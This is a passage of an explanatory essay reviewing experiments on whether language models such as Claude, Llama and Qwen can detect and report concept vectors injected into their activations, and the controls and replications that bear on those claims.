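Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was roughly two thirds of the way through the network. On 100 trials without an injection, none of the released Claude models claimed to detect one. A model that gives false alarms 3% of the time could still give none in 100 trials. If half of the trials had injections, a model with that false-alarm rate and a 20% success rate would make 20 correct detections for every 3 false alarms, so about 87% of its claims to detect an injection would be correct.

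Models usually miss weak injections, and strong ones dominate the answer. For example, a model injected with "dust" may claim to see a speck of it. Sometimes the concept affects what the model writes but not what it reports. After an injection of "ocean", a model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." In another case, the model wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a denial, noticed that this was odd, and changed its answer.

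Opus 4.1 was best at detecting abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Random vectors, which stand for nothing in particular, had to be much stronger before the model detected any of them, and at that strength it detected 9 out of 100. Models that had been through only the first stage of training gave so many false alarms that their correct answers were no evidence of detection.

The model also does much better when told what to look for. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just two of the 50 replies suggested any awareness of the injected concept.

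Injecting a vector for a concept such as bread makes a model more likely to write about that concept, so the model might claim to detect a thought about bread only because the claim lets it mention bread. To test this, Lindsey told the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The model could then mention bread without claiming a detection, but it still detected 18% of injections.

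### Words put in the model's mouth

In another experiment, Lindsey showed Claude a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and filled in Claude's reply with an unrelated word such as "bread". Lindsey then asked whether Claude had meant to say the word, and Claude usually said it was an accident.

Claude apologised less often for the word "bread" in its reply if Lindsey had injected the concept of bread before the reply, while Claude was reading the sentence. Injecting a different concept, or injecting bread after the reply, did not have the same effect. Claude could still copy out the original sentence, so the injection had not simply overwritten the text. The injection would have made no difference if Claude had relied on the text alone to judge whether it had meant the word, so it must have drawn on its activations from before the word appeared.

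When Claude accepted the word "bread", it also made up a reason for having thought of it. People in the choice-blindness experiments similarly defended choosing a photograph they had rejected. But Lindsey had changed the internal evidence as well as the choice, and Claude's answer followed that evidence.

It is less clear what Claude detected in this case. It might have registered that it was about to say "bread", or the injection might just have made "bread" fit better with what came before, so that it no longer looked like a mistake. A model need not represent its own intention to judge whether a word fits. The injection worked best a little over halfway through the network, at a different layer from the first experiment, and Lindsey concludes that the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

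### A push towards "yes"

The injected vector might make the model more likely to say "yes" to any question and also more likely to produce the word for the injected concept. Together, these effects would look like detection. Lindsey checked for the bias toward "yes" by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer is "no". Opus 4.1 did not say "yes" any more often.

However, researchers can miss a push toward "yes" if they only count answers. Suppose an injection multiplies the odds of "yes" by 25. If the odds start at 1 to 100 on the question about injected thoughts, they rise to 1 to 4, and the model says "yes" on 20% of trials. If they start at 1 to 100,000 on the question of whether humans can breathe underwater, the new odds are still only 1 to 4,000, and the researchers will probably never see a "yes".

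In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) measured how far an injection pushes a model towards answering "yes". They compared the scores that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, gave to "yes" and "no" before choosing between them. Without an injection, "yes" scored 3.96 lower than "no" on the question about injected thoughts, which makes "no" about 52 times as likely. Their strongest injection at the first layer shifted the difference towards "yes" by 3.19 on that question and by 3.22 on questions such as "Is the Earth flat?"

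The two shifts were almost identical at every layer and strength the researchers tried, with a correlation of 0.999. After correcting for the model's initial preference for "no", they could have credited it with 97.3% accuracy at detecting the strongest injections, but the general push toward "yes" explained all of that accuracy. *Introspection or entropy?* makes a similar comparison and argues that current open models do not meet its conditions for introspection.

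These results do not show that the same is true of Claude, which is much larger and gave no sign of a general push toward "yes". But Lindsey's control would be more convincing if it compared the probabilities of a "yes" answer, or used questions that Claude was about as close to answering "yes" as the question about injected thoughts.

An injection could also push a model only toward claims about injected thoughts. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) discusses work by Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. As one control, they showed a model a transcript and asked whether *another* model had an injected thought. The model had no evidence about the other one. Yet when it had an injection itself, it often said "yes", and for injections at many layers it did so about as often as when asked about itself.

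These models may never have detected anything, or they may have noticed something and attributed it to whichever model the question was about. The second would be an error about *who* is in a state, which Shoemaker thought impossible in ordinary self-awareness. The same models also sometimes said "yes" when a prompt in the same format asked whether someone was injecting thoughts into a cow, but at most about 16% of the time, compared with 30–60% for the real question. The format therefore explains only part of the effect.

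### Noticing that something is there but not what it is

Lederman and Mahowald argue that models can detect that something has happened without being able to identify it. Their wrong guesses tend to be common, concrete things, most often "apple". These guesses typically come about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones can take around 40, perhaps because the continuing injection needs time to shift the model from its default guess. If the injection stops before the reply begins, the models report detecting something about as often, but they name the concept much less often if the injection was in the middle or later layers.

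Lindsey similarly found that one version of Claude Opus 4 often gave false alarms, and that the words it most often claimed to detect were "apple" and "elephant". If a model detects a disturbance and then guesses its likely content, its reply is partly a report and partly a confabulation.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested whether information about an injected concept survives after the injection ends. They injected a concept vector into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers, only while it processed an opening message and a fixed reply. They then removed the vector and asked the model about the injection in the next message. The model had written nothing during the injection, so any information about it had to come from activations stored while it processed the earlier messages.

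In one version, they listed nine concepts in a random order and asked for the number of the injected one. They scored the answers by mutual information, which measures how much an answer reduces the uncertainty about the true concept. Nine equally likely concepts give

log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits of uncertainty

With the best prompt, the answers reduced uncertainty about the planted concept by 1.66 bits. That left 1.51 bits, about as much uncertainty as among three equally likely concepts (2^1.51 ≈ 2.8). The answers were nearly always right for "programming" and 86% of the time for "truth", but never for "cats" or "bread".

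Neither a general disturbance nor a tendency to output the injected word could produce this result, because the answer was a number whose meaning changed from trial to trial. But the researchers read these answers from layer 62, and much of the information was lost in the last layers before the model's output. Lederman and Mahowald object that such a reading shows only that an injection's effects persist, not that the model recognises them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. The information about the concept was greatest with a prompt under which the model detected injections no better than chance, so a model can carry information about which concept was injected without being able to report that an injection occurred.

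### Locating a disturbance

Hahami and colleagues found that Llama's "yes" answers were worthless as evidence, so they asked it questions where a push towards "yes" would not help. They injected a concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked which injection was stronger. They then swapped the strengths so that a preference for the first or second sentence would cancel out. Llama was right up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When they injected a concept into one of ten sentences, Llama found the right sentence up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The model could therefore judge an injection's strength and its location in the text. Rubin and colleagues' results with OLMo show a similar ability.

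Both abilities disappeared when the injection came after about the tenth of Llama's 32 layers. To find out why, Hahami and colleagues followed a single early injection through the network. In the next layer, every attention head shifted most towards the altered sentence, but the answer developed slowly while the disturbance faded. With five sentences to choose from, the model's internal activations favoured the right one 28% of the time at layer 4 and 72% at layer 20. A late injection therefore leaves the model too few layers to turn the disturbance into an answer.

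Hahami and colleagues conclude that Llama detects injected states using the same general mechanisms it uses for any text, with no special circuit for introspection. Claude did best with injections two thirds of the way through its layers, where Llama failed completely, so Claude may use a different mechanism.

The text doesn't show which sentence the researchers altered, so someone reading the transcript could only guess. In that respect Llama has privileged access. But the altered sentence might stand out to the model the way a red word stands out on a page of black text. Someone who points to the red word is reporting something about the page and need not have represented anything about their own vision.

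### Tampering or strange text

Singh and colleagues found that models asked whether someone had tampered with their activations could not reliably tell such tampering from changes to the input text. The researchers conclude that the models were detecting anomalies in general. Similarly, a person who feels the floor tilt may not know whether they are dizzy or on a boat that has started to roll. They have noticed something real, but it doesn't yet tell them anything about their own sense of balance.

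Pearson-Vogel and colleagues told Qwen in some prompts that they had injected a concept into its activations, which was true, and in others that they had fine-tuned its weights, which was false. Qwen detected injections about as well in both cases, so it did not seem to identify what kind of change it was detecting.

An experiment by Lindsey partly answers whether models can distinguish an injected concept from text they read. Claude models read a sentence while Lindsey injected an unrelated concept. When asked what word they were thinking about, they often gave one related to the concept, and when asked to repeat the sentence, they could copy it exactly. All the models did well above chance on both tasks together, so the injected concept did not just seem like extra text. However, the question specified which kind of information to report. Singh and colleagues' test is harder because the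 model has to work out where the oddity came from without that cue.

Researchers have not yet tried that test on the signal that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found. Singh and colleagues also report that a larger Qwen model did not detect injections in their set-up. But Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that this model's accuracy rose from 55% to at least 79% when they added a document on any topic to the prompt. Differences in prompt wording may therefore explain part of the disagreement.

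### A signal that fades before the answer

When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave the smaller Qwen model only an accurate description of the injection, it assigned "yes" a probability of 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one, so its replies alone would suggest that it had noticed nothing. When they added the abstract of Lindsey's paper and an explanation of how a model can draw on its stored activations, the probability rose to 39.9% after an injection but only to 0.8% without one.

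To see how the answer develops inside the network, the researchers also took the model's last step, which turns activations into scores for tokens, and applied it to earlier layers. After an injection into layers 21 to 42, the scores began to favour "yes" at around layer 48 and did so almost totally by around layer 60. This preference then fell sharply in the last two or three layers.

This evidence is more direct than the evidence from Ferrara's probes because it uses the model's own scoring of words, but a preference for certain words in a middle layer is still not a report. The last layers might be suppressing something the model has recognised, or correcting a crude first reaction.

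It is also unclear whether the explanation helped Qwen by teaching it how to look inward, because Qwen did even better with one prompt that had no explanation. Averaged over trials with and without injections, Qwen was right 50% of the time with the accurate description alone, 70% with the explanation, and 84% when the prompt replaced the explanation with meaningless filler and asked only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient". In Llama 3.3 70B, the explanation reduced accuracy from 75% to 38%, which is worse than guessing.

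The question about salience may be easier because a model with "bread" in its stored activations could answer it from that first-order state, without representing that anyone had put it there. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that models can report an intervention, not that they monitor their own states.

Their controls do not fully rule out a general push toward "yes". Answers to factual questions with an obvious answer moved by less than 0.2 percentage points. But a rise from 0.8% to 39.9% multiplies the odds by about 80, and the same push on a question with odds of 1 to 100,000 would raise the probability of "yes" by less than 0.1 points. It would have a larger effect on questions that often confuse the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Answers to those questions shifted by up to 25.8 points, and with some prompts they shifted more than the answers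 about injection did. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect, so any push must come from the concept vectors.

### The default "no"

Uzay Macar and colleagues have traced a mechanism that could explain why a model leans towards "yes" and then says "no". As Pearson-Vogel and colleagues describe it, certain features in the later layers of Gemma 3 27B act as gates that produce "no" by default, and features in earlier layers switch the gates off when they respond to signs of an injection. The model could then detect an injection with very little information about the injected concept, because a sign that something is unusual would be enough to switch the gates off.

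The ability to detect planted states was absent before the later stages of training, which fits Lindsey's results with Claude. Those stages also seem to make models less likely to use it. When Macar and colleagues removed the pattern of activations that normally leads the model to refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

The model may have become more willing to say "yes" without getting any better at telling trials with a planted state from trials without one. In signal detection theory, this ability is measured by the distance between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, after both are converted to standard deviations. For rates of 63.8% and 7.3%, the distance is about 1.8. If the earlier false-alarm rate was 0.1%, too low to show up in the experiment, the distance was about the same before the change. In that case, the model could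 already tell the trials apart about as well, but its habit of refusing mostly kept this from showing in its answers.

A small amount of training can have a similar effect. When the researchers trained a single vector and added it to the model's activations on every run, detection rose by 75 percentage points for concepts outside the training examples, with no increase in false alarms. The vector is the same whether or not a concept has been injected, so the information about which runs have an injection must come from the rest of the network.

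Results from more extensive fine-tuning are harder to interpret. Hahami and colleagues cite work by Joshua Fonseca Rivera, who trained a model with about 7 billion parameters to detect injections, but they worry that such models may learn shortcuts. The same worry applies to Ferrara's model, which got all 200 test cases right after fine-tuning. Training could teach a model to recognise one kind of disturbance, as it can teach a model to recognise spam, without improving its reports of anything else. Researchers could test whether a model trained to detect injections also gets better at reporting other things, such as the attribute weights behind its choices.

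### A year of replications

*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026) reruns the existing injection experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller tested how much of the apparent introspection could be explained in other ways, and how accurate answers relate to models' tendency to deny that they have mental states. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy". Other factors can explain much of the evidence and generally weaken the case that language models introspect, though Shiller does not think the question is settled.

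This conclusion depends partly on prior expectations. Shiller holds that we should not assume current training is likely to produce introspection, which seems reasonable given what training rewards. Someone who expected introspection to emerge could remain undecided after seeing the same messy results.

Only the leading companies can run these experiments on the models most likely to be capable of introspection. Open models show similar behaviour that has simpler explanations, so Shiller argues that researchers at those companies now have to show that their own models are different. Anthropic could do much of this by repeating the stricter controls on Claude. It could compare the odds of "yes" on matched questions, ask Claude about injections in another model, and test whether Claude can tell an injection from strange text.

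### From planted states to ordinary ones

Even a model that passed all these tests might be unable to report its ordinary processing. Lindsey warns that injection puts models in a situation unlike any they meet in training or use, so it is unclear how far the results carry over. If models succeed by noticing that something is out of place, there is reason to expect that the results won't carry over to cases like Claude adding 36 and 59, where nothing was out of place.

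The experiment that prefilled words in Claude's response is closer to ordinary use, because even with no injection, and no mention of one, Claude said it had not meant to say the unlikely word. The injection only showed what Claude based that judgment on. This suggests that, at least in that setting, models use their earlier activations to judge whether they meant to say something.

But "bread" is still something the model represents, like the shopper's thought that A is cheap. A concept vector is a pattern of activations that later layers can read, whereas the weight the shopper gives to price is not. Detecting "bread" is therefore little evidence about whether a model could report such a weight. To test that, researchers would have to plant a way of choosing, such as a weight on price.

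Lindsey describes a closely related study by Wang and colleagues. Betley's team had fine-tuned models to take risks and found that the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. Wang and colleagues got a similar result when training could change only a single vector added to the activations. The vector made the model choose risky options, and the model also reported this tendency, although nobody had told it about the vector or the tendency.

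As with Betley's models, the vector might just make the model more likely to say "bold". One way to check, based on Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' shuffled list, would be to have the model pick its own tendency from a numbered list in random order. A preference for bold words would not by itself determine which number it gave. The model would still have to connect the description to itself. To test whether it does, the researchers could also ask it to pick another model's tendency and see whether it gives the same answer.
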